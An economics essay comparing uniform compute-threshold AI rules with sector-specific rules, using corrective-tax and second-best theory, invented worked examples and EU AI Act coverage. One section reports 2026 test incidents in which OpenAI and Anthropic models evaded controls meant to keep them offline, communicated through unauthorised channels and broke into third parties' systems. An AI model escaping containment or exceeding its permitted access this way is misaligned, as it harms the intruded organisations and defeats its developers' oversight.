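# Uniform compute rules or sector-specific rules for AI: a second-best analysis

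## The two kinds of AI rule, and what economists mean by second best

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with two kinds of rule, and most use both. A uniform rule treats all AI alike, whatever its use. In practice, it gives the same duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, to the developer of every model above a threshold, usually an amount of computing. A sector-specific rule varies with the use. A company that sells software for reading X-rays deals with the medical-device regulator, while a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants deals with the banking regulator, which has different requirements.

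A uniform rule is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but it puts the same duties on a model that mostly drafts emails and a model that mostly advises on chemistry. A sector rule can match its requirements to the danger in each sector, provided that somebody knows that danger, writes the rule and enforces its boundaries. Economists have studied a similar choice for decades, which is whether a government should put one tax rate on several activities that do unequal harm or a separate rate on each. Their answer includes formulas for the loss from using a single rate, which makes it useful to anyone who has to choose or judge an AI rule.

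### Computing or use

Most uniform rules are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, which takes multiplications and additions. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip completes per second, and the seconds of training. Ten thousand chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, need about a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real clusters take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. The EU AI Act, the European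 Union's general law on AI, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Policy people often describe AI rules as "horizontal" or "vertical". In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described a horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation covering the many effects of AI, and a vertical approach as separate regulations for separate applications or types of AI. By that definition, the EU AI Act leans horizontal. China's early rules lean vertical, with one for recommendation algorithms and another for software that generates synthetic media, although both use the same registry of algorithms.

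But a single statute can contain very different rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, which depend on how a system is used. Software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk and carries heavy duties, while most AI carries few or none. The Act also imposes duties on general-purpose models, which apply before anyone knows what customers will do with them. People call both parts horizontal because they cut across industries, but their economics are very different.

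A better test is whether the duty changes when the same model is put to a different use. It doesn't change under a compute threshold, but it does under the high-risk rules, so those rules are sector-specific, at least mostly. But exam scoring and credit scoring are in the same high-risk level and have the same general duties, so the Act is uniform within a level and varies between levels.

The Carnegie Endowment concluded that neither approach works alone, because a purely horizontal law cannot set meaningful requirements for every application and an uncoordinated set of vertical laws makes compliance confusing. That seems right, but Carnegie based its judgement on two young regimes, and the EU's was still a draft. It also left open how much of each approach to use, which can't be decided without some way of measuring the loss from each.

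### A price on harm to others

External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm that falls on people other than those who make or use a product and that its price leaves out. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Ohio's data-centre corridor, where the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A corrective tax equals the external harm of one more unit of the activity, so that whoever decides on that unit faces its full cost. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920 with industrial smoke among his examples.

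In a hypothetical example, a company sells automated marketing calls in batches of a thousand. Each batch costs $3 to supply and sells for $3. Five customers each want one batch, which they value at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. The people who answer the calls together lose time worth $2.50 per batch, and nobody compensates them.

With no tax, four customers buy. The one who values a batch at $4 gains $1 from it and costs strangers $2.50, so that sale leaves society $1.50 worse off. A tax of $2.50 raises the price to $5.50, and that customer stops buying. The other three still buy, as they should, because each one's gain before the tax is larger than the harm to strangers.

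| Tax per batch | Batches sold | Value to customers above supply cost | Harm to people called | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $16 | $10 | $6 |
| $2.50 | 3 | $15 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| $4 | 2 | $12 | $5 | $7 |

The last column leaves out the tax itself, because the tax only moves money from customers to the government. The deadweight loss is the amount by which a row falls short of the best row. It is $1.50 with no tax and $0.50 with a $4 tax, which drives away a customer whose batch was worth more than the harm it would have done. Even the right tax leaves $7.50 of harm in place. As Faivre and Cen point out, the people called don't necessarily get any of the revenue under the theory, and a legislature has to decide that separately.

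### Regulation as a shadow tax

AI law so far imposes mostly duties and very few taxes. Economists apply the theory to duties by treating the cost per unit that a regulation adds as a shadow tax. Fuel-economy standards for cars are a well-studied case. They set an average that each maker's cars must meet together, so a maker that sells an inefficient car must sell more of its efficient ones to compensate. Davis and Knittel (2016), in *Are Fuel Economy Standards Regressive?*, show that this acts as an implicit tax on inefficient cars and an implicit subsidy for efficient ones. Where makers can trade their obligations, the permit price gives the exact size of both.

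A testing duty on AI affects the price in much the same way as the tax. If it adds $2.50 to the cost of a batch of calls, the price rises to $5.50 and the same customer drops out. But the tax raises $7.50 that the government can spend, while the duty uses up $7.50 worth of testers' time. If the testing did nothing to make the calls less annoying, the net benefit would be zero, compared with $7.50 under the tax and $6 with no rule. If it removed the whole nuisance, the duty would do exactly as well as the tax. To beat having no rule, it must remove more than $2 of the $2.50 harm per batch. Describing the effect of a duty therefore takes two numbers, what it adds to cost and how much harm per unit it removes, while a tax takes only one.

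AI rules also differ from taxes in their fixed costs. A tax bill grows with sales, but much of what AI law requires (documentation, a risk-management system, someone to run them) costs about the same for a firm with ten customers as for a firm with ten million. A $300,000 duty averages 30 cents per batch for a firm that sells a million batches and $30 per batch for one that sells ten thousand. The duty affects whether a firm enters the market, but once the firm has paid, it has no reason to sell fewer batches. Faivre and Cen count lower fixed costs among the advantages of taxes, since even small firms already know how to file them and may not need the new compliance team that AI-specific rules can require.

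A firm can treat a tax as a fee and carry on for as long as paying it is profitable, but it has no such option under a ban. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases. The ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. A ban is the right policy when the harm exceeds what any buyer would gain. It can be modelled as a tax too high for anyone to pay, but this adds little to the analysis.

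A more serious objection concerns rights. Faivre and Cen argue that privacy loss and discriminatory decisions may be poor candidates for taxation even if someone could measure them, because a price implies that some quantity of violation is acceptable once the firm has paid. Every enforcement budget already tolerates some violations, and an economist could call that an implicit price, but it doesn't mean a bank may pay for permission to discriminate. The practical approach is probably to treat such rights as limits that any rule must respect, and to use the tax arithmetic for the cost of respecting them and for harms that can be traded off against benefits. This leaves a fair amount outside the theory, since hiring and credit are both on the EU's high-risk list.

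### Second best

An ideal economy satisfies many conditions, such as prices that match costs and a tax on each external harm. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions can never be met, satisfying the others is generally no longer the best policy and may make things worse. The second best is the best policy available under that constraint.

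Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, reprints Lancaster's own illustration. An economy has three sectors: one competitive, one monopoly that nobody can change, and one monopoly whose price the government sets. Setting that price somewhat above the cost of producing one more unit works better than setting it equal to that cost, which is the usual advice. The other monopoly overcharges, so if the regulated product were priced at cost, it would be relatively cheap and people would buy more of it than is efficient.

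An AI version, again with invented numbers, runs as follows. Patients can take a health question to a specialist diagnostic tool that does $2 of external harm per consultation, or to a general chatbot that does $5. The regulator can put a charge on the tool and cannot touch the chatbot. Pigou's rule would set the charge at $2. But some of the patients it drives off will go to the chatbot. If both products sell at cost and the share who switch is D, the best charge is

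t = h₁ − D × h₂

where h₁ is the tool's harm and h₂ the chatbot's. With 30% switching, the best charge is $2 − 0.3 × $5 = $0.50. With half of them switching it is minus $0.50, so the regulator should subsidise the tool. Getting one price "right" while the other stays wrong would have done damage.

Simple rules can still hold in a second-best setting. Kaplow (2006), in *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation*, studied a different constraint, that income taxes already discourage work. Many economists had concluded from this that environmental taxes should depart from Pigou's rule. Kaplow found that in a basic version of the problem, the government can still follow that rule and set each commodity's tax equal to the harm it causes. If it adjusts the income tax to match, it can leave everyone better off. But his model lets the government tax each commodity separately,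 which a regulator of general-purpose AI cannot easily do.

Much therefore depends on what the constraint is. *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey article in the *Pacific Economic Review*, describes how the field moved from studying distortions in other markets to studying limits on the government's own instruments and information. AI fits the later form because the regulator cannot easily see or price each use. A developer sells access to one model to thousands of businesses, which build it into products for customers the developer never meets. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it privately. Finding out who uses a model for what is possible in principle, but it takes inspectors, reporting and definitions that firms will dispute.

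Suppose clinics also buy the automated calls, for appointment reminders that patients are glad to get, and five clinics value a batch at the same $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. The reminders cause no external harm, so the ideal policy taxes marketing at $2.50 and reminders at nothing. If nobody can tell the batches apart, one tax must cover both. A tax of $2.50 on everything stops the harmful fourth marketing batch, but it also stops a clinic's batch worth $1 more than it costs to supply. That loses $1 compared with the ideal policy, while having no tax loses $1.50, so a single rate is better than no tax here. A system for telling the calls apart is worth having if it costs less than $1 to run. Faivre and Cen use the same logic when they describe a uniform proxy rate as a "second-best approximation" for harms whose exact cost varies.

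The ranking depends on the numbers. If the clinics' lost batch had been worth $2, having no tax would have been better than a $2.50 tax on everything. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* argues more generally, against the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, that no policy, including the status quo, should be presumed best in advance. So neither a simple rule nor waiting until we know more is the right choice by default.

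### Taxes meant for something else

Most of the 2026 argument about taxing AI has little to do with any of this. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) collects levies on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, whose aims include raising public revenue, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a US proposal to tax tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. ITEP, an American tax-policy institute, lists three broad uses for Congress's taxing power over AI, and only one is to address external harms.

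The right tax rate depends on the aim. In the marketing-call example, a treasury that wanted as much money as possible would charge $5 a batch, twice the harm, and collect $10 from two customers. A tax meant to correct for the harm would be $2.50 a batch, with revenue as a by-product. A government that mainly wanted fewer calls would set yet another rate. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, make the related point that raising revenue and slowing AI conflict, since a tax that sharply cuts use also leaves less to tax.

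Some well-known objections to compute taxes therefore do not apply to compute thresholds, or apply only in part. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advise against taxing compute for revenue while humans still account for most consumption, because compute is an input to other production and taxing it discourages investment. They explicitly set aside external harms. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, repeats the argument about inputs and adds one that does apply to corrective policy. If training produces knowledge that other firms use without paying, compute has external benefits too, and the right corrective rate could be a subsidy. He is sceptical of all such estimates, including those from his own side. A regulator still has to subtract the benefits from the harms before setting a rate.

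A tax meant to slow automation can be corrective. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the external harm is the demand other firms lose when a firm replaces workers who spent their income there. If automating a job destroys ℓ dollars of demand spread evenly over N firms, the automating firm bears only ℓ/N, and the tax charges it for the rest, τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N). With $10,000 of lost demand and ten firms, the tax is $9,000. A tax is corrective when its rate is set according to a harm to others, whatever that harm is. Only this sense of "corrective" helps in choosing between uniform and sector-specific rules, because it allows the right rate to differ from use to use.

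Comparing the two kinds of rule starts with separating the harms that come with a model from those that come with its use. The next steps are to set the best uniform rate, calculate the loss from uniformity, test whether training compute tracks harm, and check whether a uniform rule leads sectors to adopt AI in the right order. The case for sector rules depends on what a regulator must know to set them, how firms will respond to the lines a rule draws, and what overlapping rules cost. It is then possible to say when a uniform rule, a sector rule or both make sense.

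## Separate the harms that come with a model from those that come with its use

A bank and a hospital can buy access to the same AI model on the same day. Part of the external harm is the same in both cases, because it comes from the model itself, and the rest depends on what each buyer does with it. Model-level harm is the part that comes with building or holding a model, whatever anybody later uses it for. Use-specific harm is the part that varies with the sector or purpose. For any use i,

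external harm = c + sᵢ

where c is the model-level harm and sᵢ the use-specific harm, each per unit of use. Three uses with invented numbers make this concrete.

| Use | Model-level harm (c) | Use-specific harm (sᵢ) | Ideal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit scoring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Clinical triage | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A unit of use might be a thousand queries, and a unit of harm a dollar. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, so a wrong answer can delay treatment. A wrong answer in an office memo mostly harms the company that wrote it, so drafting has no use-specific external harm. The numbers exclude any harm the user already pays for. If a hospital compensated every patient it harmed, its costs would already include triage errors, and a further charge would count them twice.

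If the use-specific harms were all zero, a uniform charge of 1 would be ideal and a sector regulator would have nothing to add. If c, the harm that comes with the model, were zero, the right charges would be 0, 3 and 8, and a single rate could match at most one of them. When both kinds of harm are present, a charge of 1 on the model, plus 3 on credit scoring and 8 on triage, makes every user pay for the full harm of their use. Economists credit Jan Tinbergen with the general rule that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets.

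Sector regulators could in principle cover both kinds of harm by charging 1, 4 and 9. But each would have to estimate c for itself, and nobody regulates office drafting as a sector. Their charges would also start only when somebody used the model in a sector, which is too late for harm that occurs earlier.

The formula is a little awkward for harm that happens once. If a model does an expected $10 million of harm before release and the developer then sells 10 million units, c is $1 a unit. That is the right figure for deciding whether the model is worth building, but charging it on each unit would deter some buyers whose use adds nothing to that harm. A single payment at the time of training would avoid this. The charge per unit is fine where harm grows with the number of people who have access.

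### Sorting actual harms

A harm is use-specific if it changes when the same model serves a different customer. Misdiagnosis is use-specific by this test, because an invented fact that would be a nuisance in a newsletter is dangerous at a triage desk, and how dangerous depends on whether a nurse checks it. The cause may still lie in the model, and a developer who makes a model less prone to invent things lowers sᵢ in several sectors at once. So c and sᵢ are separate only for a given model, and a medical regulator may sometimes find it cheaper to require a better model than more checking by nurses.

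Discrimination in lending also belongs on the use side, though it too has causes that arise earlier, when the model is developed. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, trace bias to unrepresentative training data, to prejudices reflected in that data, and to the objectives developers choose. They also note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A model's developer can't satisfy all of them for every future decision, so someone who knows the particular decision has to choose among them. The 3 in the table leaves out unlawful discrimination and covers only harm that can be traded off, such as refusing loans to people who would have repaid.

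Theft of a model's weights, by contrast, is a harm that comes with the model. A thief gets all of the model's capabilities and can try to remove its safeguards, whether the developer's customers were hospitals or law firms.

Help with cyberattacks is harder to classify. An attack is a use, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the same ability can write phishing emails and legitimate marketing copy. Read literally, this makes the harm use-specific, with an enormous sᵢ for attacking and none for marketing. But attackers don't register with a regulator and will not pay a charge on attacks. The regulator can reach only the developer and whoever sells access, and neither can reliably tell attackers from legitimate customers. In practice, most of this harm has to go into c, as the expected damage from giving one more unit of access to somebody whose purpose is unknown. This is a second-best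 choice, and it makes legitimate customers pay for harm that attackers cause.

Curl and Rozenshtein draw a similar line between harms that can be identified without context and harms that can't. They recommend addressing the first kind early in the supply chain and the second kind later, where people know how AI is being used. They think the first kind is rare, which would make c small and sector rules most of what a government needs. However, they consider only harms from using AI, not those that arise while companies create it, and events a few months later made that omission important.

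### Harm with no customer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only in-house was the main source of this activity.

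Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which a model acting as an agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) had entered a real organisation's systems. Press accounts often describe these as escapes too, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction on that point. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, while the models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one case the model stopped its attack after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise.

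Nobody had sold anything in these cases. The victims had not signed up for a test, and there was no bank or clinic whose regulator could have stepped in. A tax on model sales would have collected nothing from the in-house model. Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic said that the protections on its public versions would have blocked the behaviour. For this kind of harm, a model may well be more dangerous before release than after.

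The cases show that c is above zero, but they are weak evidence about its size. Anthropic judged that its models had stayed within a narrow scope and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it also reported that the model still took offensive actions after the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

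### Does capability do harm by itself?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that c is a mistake, because a file of weights on a disk hurts nobody. Somebody has to run the model for some purpose, and any harm then comes from that use. Even in the 2026 cases the companies were using their models, for testing.

Model-level harm depends on precautions as well as on what the model can do. The same model does less damage in a secure environment than in a poorly secured one, and stolen weights are a smaller problem if the thief cannot afford the chips to run them. A rule based only on capability, or on a proxy such as training compute, will burden a careful developer as heavily as a careless one.

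But the sceptic's argument doesn't show that sector rules are enough. Someone has to run a model in every sector, so that fact doesn't make a harm depend on the sector or purpose. Testing happens before a model reaches any sector, and a stolen model can be put to any use, so a regulator who waited for a recognisable use would have no rule for either. The sceptic is more convincing in saying that many models are too weak to do much harm of this sort. For those models, c is close to zero, and a uniform charge would fall mostly on harmless uses such as drafting memos.

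### Whether the EU's rules cover it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Office began enforcement with 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital reported that the Office asked, among other things, how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models.

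OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the test incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, but that the Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

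It isn't clear that the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his remarks and the opposing view of an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but said it becomes enforceable once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

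It is also disputed whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses in-house and never sells. Pistillo (2025) examines the Act clause by clause in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and calls the question open. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". This favours coverage, but the wording concerns AI systems, meaning complete products built around a model. For general-purpose models themselves, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts anything a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research, which might describe an in-house research model.

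The European Commission takes a fairly broad view of "placing on the market". Its *General FAQ* includes internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a public chatbot would seem to count. A model that only helps engineers write the next model is much less certain to count, and that may be the more worrying case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that anything kept in-house is out of scope.

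Pistillo notes that the Act's duties on the most capable models apply throughout a model's life, including its development, provided that the Act covers the model at all. A developer that plans to sell a model therefore has duties while building it, but one that keeps an equally dangerous model in-house may have none. Selling a model adds risks of misuse, so some difference is reasonable, but the people whose systems an agent enters during a test lose the same amount whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. There is good reason to go easy on research, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and a charge on every test would mean fewer tests. That is a reason to regulate how developers contain their tests rather than to exempt research outright.

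### A charge or a limit

If we treat c in the formula as a price, the right price for model-level harm may be hard to find, and some versions of it give developers the wrong incentive. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million incident during testing, and spending $2 million on better isolation would cut the chance to 1%. The isolation is worth buying because it prevents $4 million of expected harm. But a flat charge of $5 million on every such model gives the developer no reason to buy it, because the charge is the same either way.

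Making developers pay for the damage they cause works better. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer-crime law, though OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But liability depends on victims noticing the harm, and Axios reported that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. If victims notice only one incident in three, the isolation in the example saves the developer about $1.3 million in expected damages, so the developer won't spend $2 million on it. A standard that requires isolation avoids this problem, as long as inspectors can check that developers comply.

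Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) gives a more general reason to consider limits. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result from a charge as from a limit. A real one has to choose before knowing what the activity is worth to the firm. Under a charge, a mistake about this shows up as too much or too little activity. Under a limit the activity stays put, and the mistake shows up as gains that the firm forgoes or harm that was not worth causing. Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. In the case of a harmful activity,

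advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (g − m) / (2g²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the firm's gain, g is how fast the gain from one more unit falls as activity grows, and m is how fast the harm from one more unit rises. If m is larger than g, the answer is negative and the limit is better.

Suppose a developer tests AI agents in batches of a hundred. When q batches are running, one more is worth 16 − q thousand dollars to the developer, though the regulator's estimate of that gain could be off by $2,000 in either direction. The agents share one environment and can tell each other what they find, so each batch is more dangerous than the last, and one more does 3q thousand dollars of harm. On the regulator's best guess, the ideal is four batches, where the gain and harm from one more are both $12,000. The regulator can charge $12,000 a batch or cap the number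 at four. Suppose the gain from each batch turns out to be $2,000 higher than expected. The table compares this case with one where the agents run in separate sealed environments and one more batch does 11 + q/4 thousand dollars of harm, which barely rises as batches are added.

| Where the agents run | Ideal batches | Batches under the charge | Batches under the limit | Loss from the charge | Loss from the limit |
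|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared environment | 4.5 | 6 | 4 | $4,500 | $500 |
| Sealed apart | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | $100 | $1,600 |

The losses are the same if the gain turns out $2,000 lower. When harm rises steeply, the charge costs nine times as much as the limit because it lets the developer expand into the dangerous range. When harm is nearly flat, the limit costs more because it blocks worthwhile tests.

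In Weitzman's model, even deep uncertainty about the harm from AI does not by itself favour limits over charges, because an error about harm alone causes the same loss under either policy. A link between harm and gain does strengthen the case for a limit. A more capable model probably makes a test more valuable and a breakout worse, so a charge would allow the most activity when it is most dangerous.

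There is little evidence on whether model-level harm rises steeply. OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in infrastructure they shared, which fits the first row. Anthropic's incidents each involved a single copy of a model that made no attempt to coordinate, and such unconnected runs look more like the second row. Theft of weights follows neither pattern, because the first theft of a model does most of the damage and a second adds little. The sensible aim is therefore to prevent the first theft, which a security standard does more directly than a price.

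Limits and standards therefore seem better for the worst model-level harms, at least where agents can interact or a single failure cannot be undone. Harm from specific uses mostly rises more steadily. The ten-thousandth credit application does about as much harm as the first, so if a regulator can measure that harm, a charge on each application should cause very little welfare loss.

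## Set the best uniform rate and calculate what uniformity costs

A charge on each credit application works only if someone can distinguish credit applications from the model's other uses. A regulator who sees only a developer's total sales can't, so they have to put the same charge on every use. They need to know how high to set it and how much better separate charges would have been.

The best uniform rate and the cost of uniformity depend on each use's external harm per unit, φ (c + s in the last section), and its demand response, b. The demand response is the number of units by which use falls when the cost of a unit rises by $1. The table keeps the same three uses, with a thousand queries as the unit, and adds invented figures for demand response and daily use. Customers pay the cost of supply plus any charge.

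| Use | External harm per unit (φ) | Demand response (b) | Units a day with no charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | $1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Credit scoring | $4 | 30 | 400 |
| Clinical triage | $9 | 20 | 300 |

### Finding the rate

Raising a uniform charge of $3 by one cent cuts drafting by 0.5 units a day, credit scoring by 0.3 and triage by 0.2. The customers who give up these units were willing to pay $3 above the cost of supply but not a cent more, so each unit was worth about $3 more to them than it cost to supply. Losing a unit of drafting therefore costs society $3 of value and prevents $1 of harm, a net loss of $2. The same calculation gives a net gain of $1 for each lost unit of credit scoring and $6 for each lost unit of triage. Multiplied by the units lost, these come to −$1.00, +$0.30 and +$1.20. The extra cent leaves society 50 cents a day better off, so $3 is too low.

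The regulator should keep raising the charge t until the gains and losses from one more cent cancel. That happens where Σb(φ − t) = 0, with Σ meaning a sum over all the uses. Rearranging gives the best uniform rate:

t* = Σbφ / Σb

The best uniform rate is the average of the harms, weighted by each use's demand response. In the example it is (50 × 1 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 9) / 100, or $3.50. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond 1973) derived the rule for congested facilities.

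The plain average of the three harms, $4.67, is the wrong rate because it gives triage as much weight as drafting. A higher charge removes two and a half times as many units of drafting as of triage, and most of those drafting units were worth having. If the charge did not change how much AI triage hospitals used, triage should get no weight, however harmful it was. The best rate would then be about $2.13, based on drafting and credit scoring alone.

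The best uniform rate is somewhat higher than the average harm per unit. With no charge, the three uses do $5,300 of harm a day over 1,700 units, or $3.12 a unit. This average would be the best rate if every use shrank by the same percentage when the charge rose. But an extra dollar reduces drafting by 5%, credit scoring by 7.5% and triage by nearly 7%.

### The loss, triangle by triangle

With the ideal charge of $1, offices would buy 950 units of drafting a day. At $3.50 they buy only 825. The least valuable of the 125 missing units was worth $1 above its supply cost, which equals its harm, so losing it causes no net loss. The most valuable was worth $3.50 above its supply cost, so losing it causes a net loss of $2.50. On a graph of dollars against units, the total loss is a triangle 125 units wide and $2.50 high, with an area of $156.25 a day.

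The width of each triangle is b times the gap between the charge and the harm, and its height is the gap itself. Adding up the areas gives the loss from any uniform rate:

loss = ½Σb(t − φ)²

For triage, the loss triangle comes from overuse. The ideal is 120 units, but at $3.50 hospitals buy 230. The harm from each of the 110 extra units exceeds its value by up to $5.50.

| Charge on every use | Loss on drafting | Loss on credit scoring | Loss on triage | Total loss a day |
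|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $240 | $810 | $1,075 |
| $3.50 (best uniform rate) | $156.25 | $3.75 | $302.50 | $462.50 |
| $4.67 (plain average) | $336 | $7 | $188 | $531 |
| $9 (triage's own rate) | $1,600 | $375 | $0 | $1,975 |

Separate charges of $1, $4 and $9 would bring the $1,075 total to zero. The best uniform rate saves $612.50 of that, or 57%.

Because the formula squares the gap, small errors in the rate add little to the loss and large errors add a lot. A regulator who picked $3 or $4 instead of $3.50 would lose only another $12.50, but any uniform rate above $7, twice the best one, does worse than no charge at all. The error to worry about in practice is the one in the last row, where a regulator sets the uniform rate to suit the most dangerous use and the loss is nearly twice what it would be with no charge.

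Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, traces the triangles to the economist Arnold Harberger, who used them in 1964. The formula is exact here because demand is a straight line. Kang shows that the same approach works for curved demand if a more complicated measure of distance replaces the square.

### Who pays too much and who pays too little

Total use is 1,350 units a day under both the best uniform rate and the three ideal charges. With straight-line demand the totals always match, because both policies remove Σbφ units. But the uniform rate removes too few units from sectors where each unit does more harm and too many from sectors where it does less. Harm is therefore $4,075 a day, compared with $3,150 under the ideal charges, and patients bear most of the difference.

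Offices pay $3.50 for a unit that does $1 of harm. On the 825 units they still buy, they pay about $2,060 a day more than the harm they do. That money goes to the government, so the loss comes from the 125 units they don't buy, such as those for a tenant's letter to a landlord or a small charity's grant application. Hospitals pay $5.50 too little per unit, and the 110 units they would drop at the right price do $990 of harm to people waiting for care. Banks pay nearly the right amount only because the harm from credit scoring happens to be close to the average.

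The formula doesn't account for whether the people who overpay are poor. Sheshinski (2004), in *On atmosphere externality and corrective taxes*, studied a case that should favour a uniform tax because the harm depends only on total consumption. The uniform tax is ideal there unless the government also wants to redistribute income. Each household then needs its own rate, made up of a common part and a part that depends on its income and demand. Kaplow's approach avoids this by leaving redistribution to the income tax, but an AI regulator doesn't set the income tax.

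The calculations so far are for a tax. A duty that added $3.50 to the cost of every unit would use up $4,725 of resources a day on the 1,350 units that remained. Even if it removed all the harm, society would be $37.50 a day worse off than with no rule, because the average unit did only $3.12 of harm before the duty. So the best uniform tax is a poor guide to how costly a uniform duty should be. Testing that costs $3.50 a unit can be worthwhile for triage and perhaps for credit scoring, but never for drafting.

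### How much the harms differ

Whether 57% is typical depends on how unequal the harms are. Kang shows that the loss left over under the best uniform rate comes from the variance of harm, V, the average squared distance from the mean. With each use weighted by its demand response, as in Diamond's formula, the result is

loss that remains = ½ × Σb × V

share of the attainable gain = t*² / (t*² + V)

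In the example, V is 9.25, so the share is 12.25 / 21.5, the same 57%. A uniform rate would get half of what is attainable if the standard deviation (the square root of V) equaled the average harm, and a fifth if it were twice the average.

Model-level harm, c, changes this share a lot. If c rises from $1 to $5 and the use-specific harms stay the same, the three uses do $5, $8 and $13 of harm. The best uniform rate rises to $7.50 and captures 86% of the attainable gain. But the remaining loss is still $462.50 a day, because adding the same amount to every harm doesn't change the differences between them. A regulator deciding whether to pay for sector rules should look at the $462.50 and ignore the 86%. A large c strengthens the case for a uniform charge over no charge, but it has almost no bearing on that decision.

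### When the charge clears the road for worse drivers

Diamond's formula assumes that each customer's demand depends only on the price that customer pays. This assumption fails on a congested road, because a toll that deters some drivers makes the road more attractive to the rest.

*Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven 2012), a set of lecture notes on Diamond's paper, has an example with two drivers, here called Ann and Bob. Ann cares about the price and Bob cares about the traffic. Starting from no toll, a small toll cuts Ann's driving by 0.5 units per dollar, and the emptier road increases Bob's by 0.15 units per dollar. Each unit of Ann's driving costs Bob 10 cents, while each unit of Bob's costs Ann 33 cents. The toll therefore gains 0.5 × $0.10, or 5 cents per dollar, because Ann drives less, and loses 0.15 × $0.33, also about 5 cents, because Bob drives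 more. The gain and loss cancel, so the best toll is zero even though each driver harms the other.

The formula t* = Σbφ / Σb still gives the right toll if b counts the whole change in use, including the response to lighter traffic. But Bob's b is then negative, so t* is no longer an ordinary average, and a regulator who measured only the response to price would set the toll too high. Diamond shows more generally that the rate should be lower when the people who do the most harm per unit tend to ignore the price and dislike congestion. He adds that the government should then spend less on relieving congestion than the direct benefits of doing so would justify, presumably because the extra room attracts the same people.

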